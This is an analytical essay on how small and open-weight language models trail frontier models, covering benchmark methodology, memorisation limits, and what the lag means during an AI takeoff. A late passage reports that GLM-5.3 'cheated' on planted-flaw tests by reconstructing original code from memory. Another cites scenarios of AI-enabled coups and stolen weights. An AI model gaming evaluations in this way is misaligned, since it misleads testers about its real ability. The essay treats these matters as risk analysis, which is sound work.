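If size requirements kept halving every few months, a tiny model could eventually reach any exam score. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, looked for limits using about 5,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and more than 2,000 that they tested themselves with the same procedure.

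The researchers estimated the 98th percentile of scores at each model size or amount of compute, instead of the best score, because the best score often comes from luck or cheating. For example, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B whose name begins with "Benchmaxx" scored 48 percent on hard mathematics problems, while the next best model built on the same base scored 8 percent.

To separate the effects of size and time, Zhang and colleagues fitted a model of the form

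logit(98th-percentile score) = α + β × log(parameters) + time trend + late-period changes

The last term lets both the overall level and the effect of size differ in the later period. The table shows the resulting estimates for 13 billion parameters and a separate estimate for models of any size trained with 10²⁴ operations. A 13-billion-parameter model uses that much compute when trained on about 12.8 trillion tokens.

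| Test | 13 billion parameters, earliest | 13 billion parameters, latest | 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 (hard competition problems) | 3% | 94% | 54% |
| MMLU-Pro | 15% | 52% | 56% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that small models have nearly reached the top in mathematics, whereas larger models keep a clear advantage in knowledge. Their own fit suggests that small models look close to large ones in mathematics largely because both score near 100 percent. If the fit uses natural logarithms, doubling a model's size in the late period multiplies its odds of a correct answer by 1.7 on MATH Level 5 and by only 1.4 on MMLU-Pro. Going from 13 to 70 billion parameters would then raise the MATH Level 5 score from 94 to 98 percent and the MMLU-Pro score from 52 to about 71 percent.

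Contamination could also have helped, because the MATH problems have been public since 2021. Zhang and colleagues checked 90 models for suspiciously high scores on a newer contest, AIME 2025, and found no clear sign of any. But they predicted those scores from results on MATH problems, so the check provides little evidence of whether MATH itself was contaminated.

### Why other tests give small models 70 percent

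Published MMLU-Pro scores above 70 percent for models of about this size don't necessarily contradict the 52 percent "ceiling". Abdin and colleagues measured a score of 70.4 percent for Microsoft's phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, but they used their own prompts and method of extracting answers.

The leaderboard's figure for phi-4 is 47.6, on a different scale. Fourrier, Habib and colleagues (2024), in *Open-LLM performances are plateauing, let’s make it steep again*, explain that the leaderboard rescales scores so that random guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 100. With ten options, guessing yields 10 percent, so phi-4's ordinary score is

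10 + 0.9 × 47.6 ≈ 53 percent

That is almost exactly Zhang and colleagues' ceiling. The remaining 17 points probably come mostly from reasoning. According to Hugging Face, the leaderboard shows the model five solved examples, then scores MMLU-Pro by how often it picks the right answer from ten options. The software compares the probabilities that the model gives to the options, so the model can't reason in writing before answering. Most developers let the model write out its reasoning first. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), for example, describes a test that prompts the model to think step by step and allows up to 8,192 tokens per answer.

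Wang and colleagues measured how much this matters by testing the same models both ways.

| Model | MMLU-Pro, direct answer | MMLU-Pro, with reasoning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.5% | 72.6% | 19.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 48.4% | 63.7% | 15.3 |
| Phi-3-medium (14 billion) | 47.5% | 55.7% | 8.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 31.5% | 35.4% | 3.9 |

On the original MMLU, reasoning changed GPT-4o's score by only 1.5 points and lowered Llama 3 8B's by nearly 4. A developer's choice of procedure therefore matters much more on the newer test.

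With either procedure, phi-4 nearly matched GPT-4o, which had come out seven months earlier. Phi-4 scored about 53 percent against GPT-4o's 53.5 with direct answers, and 70.4 against 72.6 with reasoning. Models smaller than phi-4 have since reached the supposed ceiling. The *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025) gives a score of 52.8 percent, with reasoning, for a 3.8-billion-parameter model.

The leaderboard grades MATH by the final answer the model writes, so the model can show its working there but not on MMLU-Pro. The gap between 94 and 52 percent in Zhang and colleagues' results therefore exaggerates the difference between mathematics and knowledge.

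The same detail affects another of their findings. On four of the leaderboard's six tests, including MMLU-Pro and GPQA, a curve fitted to one period's models also described the next period's well, and it still marked the upper limit for models released up to March 2026. If taken literally, this result means that better methods had hardly reduced the compute needed for a given score on those tests, and a would be close to 1. However, a test that leaves no room for reasoning can't measure improvements in reasoning, so the result is compatible with much higher estimates of a from other tests. It does suggest that the knowledge a model can produce immediately still depends heavily on compute.

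Post-training fits the same pattern. Zhang and colleagues found that before post-training, models already scored close to the upper limit on MMLU-Pro but far below the limit on MATH Level 5. Post-training taught the models to solve problems but added little knowledge.

### Facts stored per parameter

The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) offers a fairer comparison of reasoning with knowledge, since every model in it could reason before answering and none scored near 100 percent. Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-4-reasoning-plus scored 78.0 percent on AIME 2025, compared with 71.4 for o1 and 70.4 for DeepSeek R1. That lead is only slightly larger than the variation between repeated runs, so it is safer to call the three models level on AIME. On GPQA Diamond, which also requires knowledge of science, Phi-4-reasoning-plus scored 69.3 percent, behind o1 at 76.7 and R1 at 73.0.

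Experiments on how much a model can memorise suggest why knowledge is harder for small models. In 2024, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models on biographies of invented people, with details such as birth dates, universities and employers. Because they generated the facts at random, they could calculate exactly how many bits of information the biographies contained and how many of those a model could reproduce.

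Models across a wide range of sizes and shapes stored about 2 bits per parameter after about 1,000 exposures to each fact during training. With 100 exposures, they stored about 1 bit per parameter. In 2025, another group, led by John Morris, used random strings to estimate a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter.

facts a model can hold (in bits) ≈ 2 × parameters

Under this rule, Phi-3-mini can hold at most 7.6 billion bits, a little under a gigabyte, and PaLM could hold 142 times as much. Better data can help a model use its capacity well but can't increase it. However, a model that has learned to check its algebra can use that skill on thousands of problems. Small models can therefore catch up on reasoning through better training, while their recall of obscure facts remains tied to their size. Phi-3-mini's poor results on TriviaQA fit this account, as do phi-4's on SimpleQA, a test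 of short factual questions. However, Abdin and colleagues say they deliberately changed phi-4's behavior on SimpleQA and accepted a lower score.

Exams probably don't come close to this limit. Allen-Zhu and Li estimated that a 7-billion-parameter model could hold more than the information in English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. Medical and science exams draw on a small part of that, and textbooks repeat the most important facts many times. But models store facts inefficiently or not at all when they appear only a few times in the training text. In the same experiments, mixing in a lot of useless text also sharply reduced what models remembered from the useful text.

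Compression may reduce recall more than exam scores. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models lost no capacity at 8 bits per parameter, but at 4 bits, the usual setting for home use, capacity fell to about 0.7 bits of knowledge per parameter. They had filled their models with facts to capacity, and ordinary models may not be that full. On exams, 4-bit versions of Gemma 4 and MedPsy lost less than a point.

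### Training small models for longer

Developers have compensated for small size by training models on far more text than the roughly 20 tokens per parameter that minimise training compute. According to Epoch AI, the amount of training text per active parameter in open-weight models has multiplied by 3.1 each year since 2022. The ratio varies widely between models. Based on Epoch AI's figures for two models from early 2024, DeepSeek LLM 67B had about 30 tokens per parameter, and DBRX, from the American company Databricks, had about 330 per active parameter.

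This trend keeps models small even as budgets grow. Compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so if compute grows fivefold a year and the ratio of tokens to parameters grows by 3.1:

growth in parameters = √(5 / 3.1) ≈ 1.3 times a year

growth in tokens = √(5 × 3.1) ≈ 3.9 times a year

Almost all the extra compute goes into longer training. At the compute-optimal ratio, parameters and tokens would each grow about 2.2-fold a year.

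The loss formula from Hoffmann and colleagues shows how far this can go. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI re-estimated its constants and obtained

L = 1.82 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2085 / D^0.366

Setting the loss equal to Chinchilla's gives the amount of text that a smaller model would need to predict text equally well:

| Parameters (billions) | Text needed (trillions of tokens) | Compute relative to Chinchilla |
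|---|---|---|
| 70 | 1.4 | 1 |
| 35 | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| 17.5 | 29 | 5.2 |
| below about 11 | no amount is enough | none is enough |

A model half the size of Chinchilla can match its loss with relatively little extra training text. A model a quarter of the size needs eight times as much text as the half-size model, which is still less than the roughly 37 trillion tokens implied by Epoch AI's compute figure for Qwen3-32B. Below about 11 billion parameters, a model can't match Chinchilla however long it trains, because the part of its loss that depends on size is already larger than the whole reducible part of Chinchilla's loss.

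Phi-3-mini nevertheless slightly outscored Chinchilla on MMLU with 3.8 billion parameters. If the formula is even roughly right, longer training on the same kind of text could not have produced that result, so Microsoft needed text from which the model learned more per token, or which at least prepared it better for exams. However, the formula predicts loss on general text rather than exam scores, and its constants reflect the training text and methods of 2022.

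## What the lag implies for the spread of capability during a takeoff

A takeoff is a period when AI progress accelerates sharply, for instance because AI systems do much of the research that improves them. All the lags measured so far come from years of slower progress, when the frontier gained at most about 15 ECI points a year. Recent estimates mostly put the best open-weight models three to eight months behind, depending on the tests and the method. If the frontier moved three times faster and the lag in months stayed the same, open-weight models would trail by three times as many points.

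A longer lag gives society more time to prepare for the misuse of new abilities, but it also leaves those abilities with only a few companies for longer. Much of the disagreement about open-weight models is over whether misuse or this concentration is the greater danger.

### Cheaper training also helps the leaders

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain how abilities can spread without the leaders losing their lead. They write a model's performance p as a function of i, the money its developer spends on training compute:

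p = f_a(f_h(i))

The function f_h converts dollars into operations and improves as chips get cheaper, while f_a converts operations into performance and improves as methods get better. An improvement in either function lowers the price of a given level of performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. For example, training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Pilz and colleagues also describe a performance effect, in which such improvements let every developer get more performance from its existing budget.

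If a dangerous ability appears at a certain level of performance, the biggest spender reaches it first, then a company with a moderate budget, and eventually an individual. By then the biggest spender has reached a higher level and may have found further abilities that nobody else has. Large developers should therefore usually meet dangerous abilities first.

Pilz and colleagues note some exceptions. A developer that tests poorly may learn what its model can do only after releasing it. Specialised models can also be dangerous even when trained with little compute. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, was trained with about a thousandth of the compute used for GPT-3, and similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon.

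The basic model assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone gets each efficiency gain at once, and that people can use only models they trained themselves. In practice, the leaders have raised their spending faster than others and increasingly keep their methods secret, which widens their lead. Published weights narrow that lead, because people who could never afford to train a model can download it the day it is released.

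The open-weight lag depends on the best-funded developers that are willing to release their weights, and their willingness can change. Epoch AI points out that Meta argued for open models in 2024 and later moved towards closed ones, while Baidu went from closed to open after DeepSeek's success with R1. A few such decisions could change the lag by months even if the technology stayed the same.

Followers can also catch up because the leaders run out of room to improve. Pilz and colleagues give the example of recognising handwritten digits, where programs have exceeded 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s. Exam scores are limited in the same way, since they can't exceed 100 percent. During a takeoff, open-weight models could match the frontier on every exam in this field while falling further behind on research or cyberattacks, where there is far more room to improve.

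### Time to prepare defences

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner treats the lag as time for society to prepare. She calls the period between a clear warning of a dangerous ability and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer", when governments and companies know what criminals will soon be able to do and can build defences. Her examples include helping operators of power grids and other critical infrastructure rework their security, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpiling protective equipment. AISI similarly describes the lag in cybersecurity as preparation time for defenders who already have access to the best closed models.

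The buffer can begin before any model has the ability, as long as people can see it coming:

time to prepare = warning before the frontier gets there + lag

Toner thought the buffer for one biological threat had already begun when OpenAI reported that its models were close to helping novices create known pathogens. She wants better forecasts partly because they lengthen the buffer.

Faster progress shortens the warning time and possibly the lag. If testers can recognise an ability when the frontier is still 7.5 ECI points short of it, they have six months' warning at 15 points a year and two months' at 45. Many of the defences on Toner's list would not speed up as much. AI might help to design a vaccine or find a software flaw in days, but people would still have to run the vaccine trials and update hospital computers.

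Toner admits that her strategy may fail if progress is very fast and several new threats arrive together. A new technique could also make already downloaded models much more dangerous without warning. More time may not be enough in some fields. Pilz and colleagues observe that even an excellent protein model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one.

### How acceleration changes the gap

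As explained earlier, the score gap equals the speed of the frontier times the lag. With a frontier speed of 15 ECI points a year and a lag of six months:

15 × 0.5 = 7.5 points

If the frontier moves three times faster and the lag stays the same:

45 × 0.5 = 22.5 points

To keep the gap at 7.5 points, followers would have to cut their lag to two months.

A gap of 22.5 ECI points is about the distance between DeepSeek R1, from January 2025, and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026. Under the ECI formula, if the leader scores 50 percent on a benchmark with the same slope as WeirdML, 0.08, a follower 7.5 points behind would score about 35 percent, and one 22.5 points behind would score about 14 percent.

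The lag changes slowly when the pace of progress changes. Suppose open-weight models are six months and 7.5 points behind when the frontier suddenly starts improving three times as fast. The table shows what happens if open-weight models speed up by the same factor immediately, six months later, or never. The last column gives the time they need to match an ability that the frontier reaches in the sixth month.

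| When followers speed up | After 6 months | After 12 months | Wait for the ability from month 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 7.5 points, 2 months behind | 7.5 points, 2 months behind | 2 months |
| Six months later | 22.5 points, 6 months behind | 22.5 points, 6 months behind | 6 months |
| Never | 22.5 points, 6 months behind | 37.5 points, 10 months behind | 18 months |

For the first six months after the frontier accelerates, followers that will later speed up look the same as followers that never will. Both are still reaching levels that the frontier passed before the acceleration, so their lag stays at six months while the gap triples. The acceleration therefore can't be detected from the lag alone during this period.

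The table also shows why the same development can help defenders but harm the balance of power. If followers never speed up, defenders get 18 months to prepare for the ability leaders reach in month 6. But the leaders would be 37.5 points ahead after a year, and their lead would still be growing.

A small version of this began in September 2024, when reasoning models more than doubled the rate of frontier progress on the ECI. In Epoch AI's data for August 2024, the best open-weight model, Llama 3.1-405B, was 1 point behind the best closed one. By mid-December, when OpenAI released o1, the gap was nearly 12 points. DeepSeek R1 cut it to 3 points in January 2025.

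Followers therefore copied the cause of that acceleration in about four months, but they did not keep the gap that small. Epoch AI found an average gap of 8 points in early 2026. One episode can't show how a larger acceleration would go, especially because OpenAI sold access to o1-preview from the start, so rivals could study what the model did.

### The case that followers keep up

Followers would benefit from much of what speeds up the leaders. Epoch AI suggests that a breakthrough can have a "four-minute mile" effect, in which proof that something is possible persuades other companies to work on it. It estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and guesses that o1 took ten times as many, though it calls the o1 figure speculative. Distillation can also save followers compute, as long as the leaders sell access to their best models. A follower's engineers can use those models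 to write code and run experiments.

If progress speeds up equally for everyone, the lag should shrink. In the simple compute model from the previous section, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute trails by a fixed number of points, so tripling the speed of progress cuts its lag to a third. For the lag to stay the same, the follower's disadvantage in effective compute would have to grow from tenfold to a thousandfold.

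Delays in learning new methods matter more than this suggests. Suppose compute keeps growing fivefold a year, and better methods account for all the extra speed. The same formula gives these lags for a follower with a tenth of the compute:

| Followers learn new methods | Lag at today's speed | Lag at triple speed |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 10 months | 3 months |
| Six months late | 13 months | 8 months |

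A six-month delay adds less than three months to the lag at today's speed, but nearly five at triple speed, when each month is also worth three times as many points. Whether followers keep up therefore depends largely on how well the leaders can keep secrets. Researchers spread methods when they change employers and talk to each other, but fewer people may know about the methods that AI systems discover inside a company.

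### The case that followers fall behind

Epoch AI names AI-run research as the main uncertainty. A company with the best models can use them in its own research before anyone else can, so the gap in ability could widen even if the gap in compute stayed the same. In April 2026, Epoch AI judged the benefit to research noticeable at most, but expected it to become much larger within a few years. Pilz and colleagues raised the same possibility in a footnote in 2023.

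Compute would probably matter more in such a period. AI systems doing research need chips to run on and more for their experiments, so a company with ten times the compute could run many more of them and test more of their ideas. Some methods also save more compute in large training runs than in small ones. Epoch AI gives the example of the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models.

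The compute gap may grow. Epoch AI expects American companies to have data centres with millions of chips soon, while export controls and weaker domestic chips hold back the Chinese developers behind most leading open-weight models. It thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, but is less sure about the longer run, when China could make better chips.

In November 2026, Tom's Hardware wrote that stricter American rules on renting out chips in Asia had reportedly delayed releases by Zhipu AI, the developer of the GLM models. It added that Anthropic had strengthened its defences against distillation and that hidden reasoning was making copying harder. It estimated that the lag could be up to nine months, a trade-press figure with no published calculation behind it. Still, both limits on chip access and obstacles to copying would matter more if the frontier were moving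 faster.

Researchers could distinguish the two cases early. If followers are keeping up, new methods should appear in open-weight models within a few months of their first use, and the score gap should stop growing soon after the frontier accelerates. If the gap keeps growing after the old lag has passed, that would be evidence that followers lack the methods or the compute to keep up.

### Models that the public cannot use

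Most published lags leave out any time a company used a model before selling it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts from the first publicly available closed model with a given score, but notes that developers may have reached that score earlier in private. If a company used a model internally for three months before selling it, the real gap is three months longer than the published lag.

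Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest example so far of defenders using the buffer before a dangerous ability spreads. Anthropic announced it in April 2026 and described it as the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattack tools from start to finish on its own. The company gave access only to selected defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that they used the model to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software.

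Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic wrote in September that the open-weight GLM-5.3 also has strong abilities of this kind. If so, the ability spread to an open-weight model about five months after the announcement of Mythos Preview. A method like Raschka's would exclude Mythos Preview because it never went on general sale, and would count from a later model. If a comparable closed model had gone on sale in June, for example, the recorded lag would be two months shorter.

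Anthropic competes with Zhipu AI and has an interest in portraying open-weight rivals as dangerous. Two models can also have the same kind of ability without being equally good at it. Barry found a cybersecurity lag of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3, which suggests that it had not fully matched Mythos Preview.

Restricting a model can lengthen the real lag, because followers can't get its answers to train on. It can also waste the extra time, because defenders who aren't given access can't use the model. In June 2026, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reported that the American government was still debating how Anthropic should release Fable 5 and Mythos 5 while programmers everywhere were trying the open-weight GLM-5.2.

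Unreleased models would distort the measured lag much more in a takeoff. In the three months a company keeps a model private, the frontier advances about 4 ECI points if it is gaining 15 points a year, and about 11 if it is gaining 45. A company would also have a stronger reason to delay a release if its best model were speeding up its own research. Outsiders might then see a steady lag behind the models on sale but be unable to measure how far small and open-weight models were behind the best unreleased ones.

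### Exam lags and long tasks

An AI system that does research or attacks a network has to complete many steps in a row. Exams are a poor guide to this, because small differences in reliability add up. If a model completes each step correctly 99 percent of the time and can't undo mistakes, it finishes a 32-step task 73 percent of the time:

0.99³² ≈ 0.73

If any mistake ends the attempt, a model that gets 99 percent of steps right finishes a 32-step task about 72 percent of the time, while one that gets 95 percent right finishes only 19 percent of the time. On an exam, the two would be just 4 points apart. Real models can often recover from a mistake, so the difference is usually less extreme, but AISI's results show a similar pattern. GLM-5.2 had a longer lag on long cybersecurity tasks than on short ones. In the long exercise, it kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to the eleventh step and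 then got stuck.

Open-weight models also lag in tests with realistic multi-stage attacks. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), the security company Irregular ran GLM-5.3 on 13 attack scenarios. The model completed three of them at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. The company had seen the same progression in closed models, beginning with GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

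Memorisation can make even practical tests unreliable. Irregular also had models look for flaws it had planted in open-source code. In about 80 percent of the successful GLM-5.3 runs that Irregular reviewed, the model had reconstructed some of the original code from memory, which could help it spot the change. Closed models did this too, so the result is a reason for caution about how testers measure ability in general, and is only weak evidence about the lag of open-weight models.

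Economic use of open-weight models seems to have lagged well behind their exam scores. R1 matched o1-preview on several exams within about four months, but SemiAnalysis writes that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. By its account, open-weight models first became able to do many of the coding and agentic tasks behind Anthropic's revenue in the summer of 2026, with Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. The claim about R1 is surely too sweeping, but it fits the evidence that exams understate how far followers trail the frontier in practical work.

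For a takeoff, the lag on long tasks is more relevant than the lag on exams. The lags in cybersecurity suggest it is a few months longer, though nobody has a good measurement of how far open-weight models trail in AI research.

### Who can run the largest open-weight models

Anyone may be able to download the weights of a leading open model, but few people have the 64 or more data-centre chips in Mozilla's configuration for Kimi K3. Someone with only one consumer card has to rely on small models, which are about a year behind the frontier. If that lag stayed the same while the frontier gained 45 ECI points a year, they would trail by about 45 points.

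Renting removes most of this obstacle for modest use. SemiAnalysis reports that Fireworks, a company that runs open models for customers, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day. AISI estimated that one 100-million-token attempt at its long cybersecurity exercise cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with $85 for the closed Claude Opus models. A small criminal group could afford many attempts at those prices. A hosting company can refuse customers or watch for misuse, but a group that rents only the chips and installs the model itself avoids that supervision.

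Running many copies of a model is expensive even when its weights are public. If a model needs 64 chips, a company with a million chips could run more than 15,000 copies, while a university with 640 could run ten. If AI systems did most research, the number of copies each organisation could run would partly determine how fast it advanced.

Pilz and colleagues note that large developers can run more copies of a model, and run them faster, than others with models of the same quality. This advantage favours defenders in some fields. For example, large developers could search for software flaws before attackers find them. The advantage helps much less where one successful attack can do great harm.

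### Concentration of power or slow adoption

Writers who expect a fast takeoff often expect power to concentrate. In *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, a leading American company uses its best models internally to speed up research and delays their release. China keeps up partly by stealing one model's weights. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that exclusive access to powerful AI could help a small group seize control of a country, because AI could replace the soldiers and officials whose cooperation the group would otherwise need.

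These arguments depend on the gap in ability, not directly on the lag. A group with a six-month lead gains little from it if six months of progress adds 7.5 points, and much more if it adds 22.5. Small advantages can also matter when organisations compete directly. Pilz and colleagues give the example of financial trading, where a slightly faster firm can earn most of the profit.

Open-weight models limit the concentration of capability by giving everyone outside the leading companies a minimum level of ability, but competition between closed developers may limit it more. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was less than a point ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro on the ECI, while the best open-weight model was 5 points behind. During a takeoff, a closed developer that automated its research first could pull ahead of the others. The lag of open-weight models would not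 show that gap, because it compares them only with whichever closed developer reached a score first.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's effects on the economy will take decades, because organisations have to find uses for new abilities and rearrange their work around them, and because safety rules slow adoption where mistakes have serious consequences. They also doubt that exams measure what matters, since a lawyer's job doesn't consist of answering bar exam questions. If they are right, whether a model becomes available a few months earlier or later hardly affects when most people benefit from it.

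The July 2026 Axios article *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* reports that most corporate work doesn't need the best model, and that Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for developers. Mozilla's chief technology officer told Axios that cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less for routine tasks. Epoch AI cautions that OpenRouter misses most use of closed models such as Claude. Still, if price and habit decide what companies adopt, older abilities can spread quickly even while frontier models pull further ahead.

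Slow adoption gives less protection against misuse, because an attacker needs only a working model and a target and doesn't have to wait for an entire industry to reorganise. AI companies can also adopt their own models faster than hospitals or banks can, so automated research could accelerate while the rest of the economy changed slowly. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about most industries, a takeoff could still happen inside a few companies.

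### Open-weight release and compute thresholds

Rules based on training compute are better for tracking the frontier than for controlling a particular ability. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations could pose systemic risk. Epoch AI's estimates put o1 above that threshold and R1 below it, although R1 scored only 3 points lower on the ECI. Regulators can also designate models below the threshold, but they first have to know which ones to examine.

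The access effect makes a fixed compute threshold less effective each year, because the same ability needs less compute. If efficiency improves threefold a year, an ability that needs 10²⁵ operations today will need about 3 × 10²⁴ a year from now. If progress were three times as fast, efficiency would improve 27-fold in that year, and the same ability would need less than 4 × 10²³. To keep covering that ability, regulators would have to lower the threshold to match, and the rule would soon cover universities and small companies.

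Toner compares this to a world where a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. Inspectors could at first watch a few large facilities, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She concludes that governments should not try to prevent the spread of a given capability indefinitely. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* adds that even nuclear controls, which are helped by a real physical bottleneck, have required decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation.

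Governments can still use a threshold to identify the companies likely to encounter a new danger first. Pilz and colleagues want governments to make those companies test their models, share what they find and assess how soon others will catch up. They expect this oversight to address the most severe risks only temporarily. In a takeoff, it would have to cover models in internal use, because much of the buffer could have passed if testing began only at public release.

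In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue that limiting the spread of AI gets harder as more developers reach the frontier, and that such limits block useful applications along with harmful ones. They recommend reducing the harm that a given level of spread would cause. This is the strongest policy if followers keep up, because controls on spread would then gain little time. It is weaker if the lag falls to two months, because that is too short for most of the necessary work unless it began well before.

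Delaying the release of open weights could gain some of that time. Toner supports the present practice, in which closed models reach new abilities first and open equivalents follow months or years later. A delay is also easier to justify for weights than for access to a hosted model, since a developer can't recall weights or restore safeguards that users have removed. But a fixed delay would leave outsiders further behind as progress accelerated. Six months would add 7.5 points to the gap at today's speed and 22.5 at triple speed, and people worried about concentration want to avoid widening the gap.

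One government's rules would also have a limited effect. On 3 December 2026, Raschka found the leading Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind the closed frontier and the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind. On those figures, an American ban on open-weight releases would not have lengthened the overall lag, while a halt to Chinese releases would have lengthened it by nearly three months.
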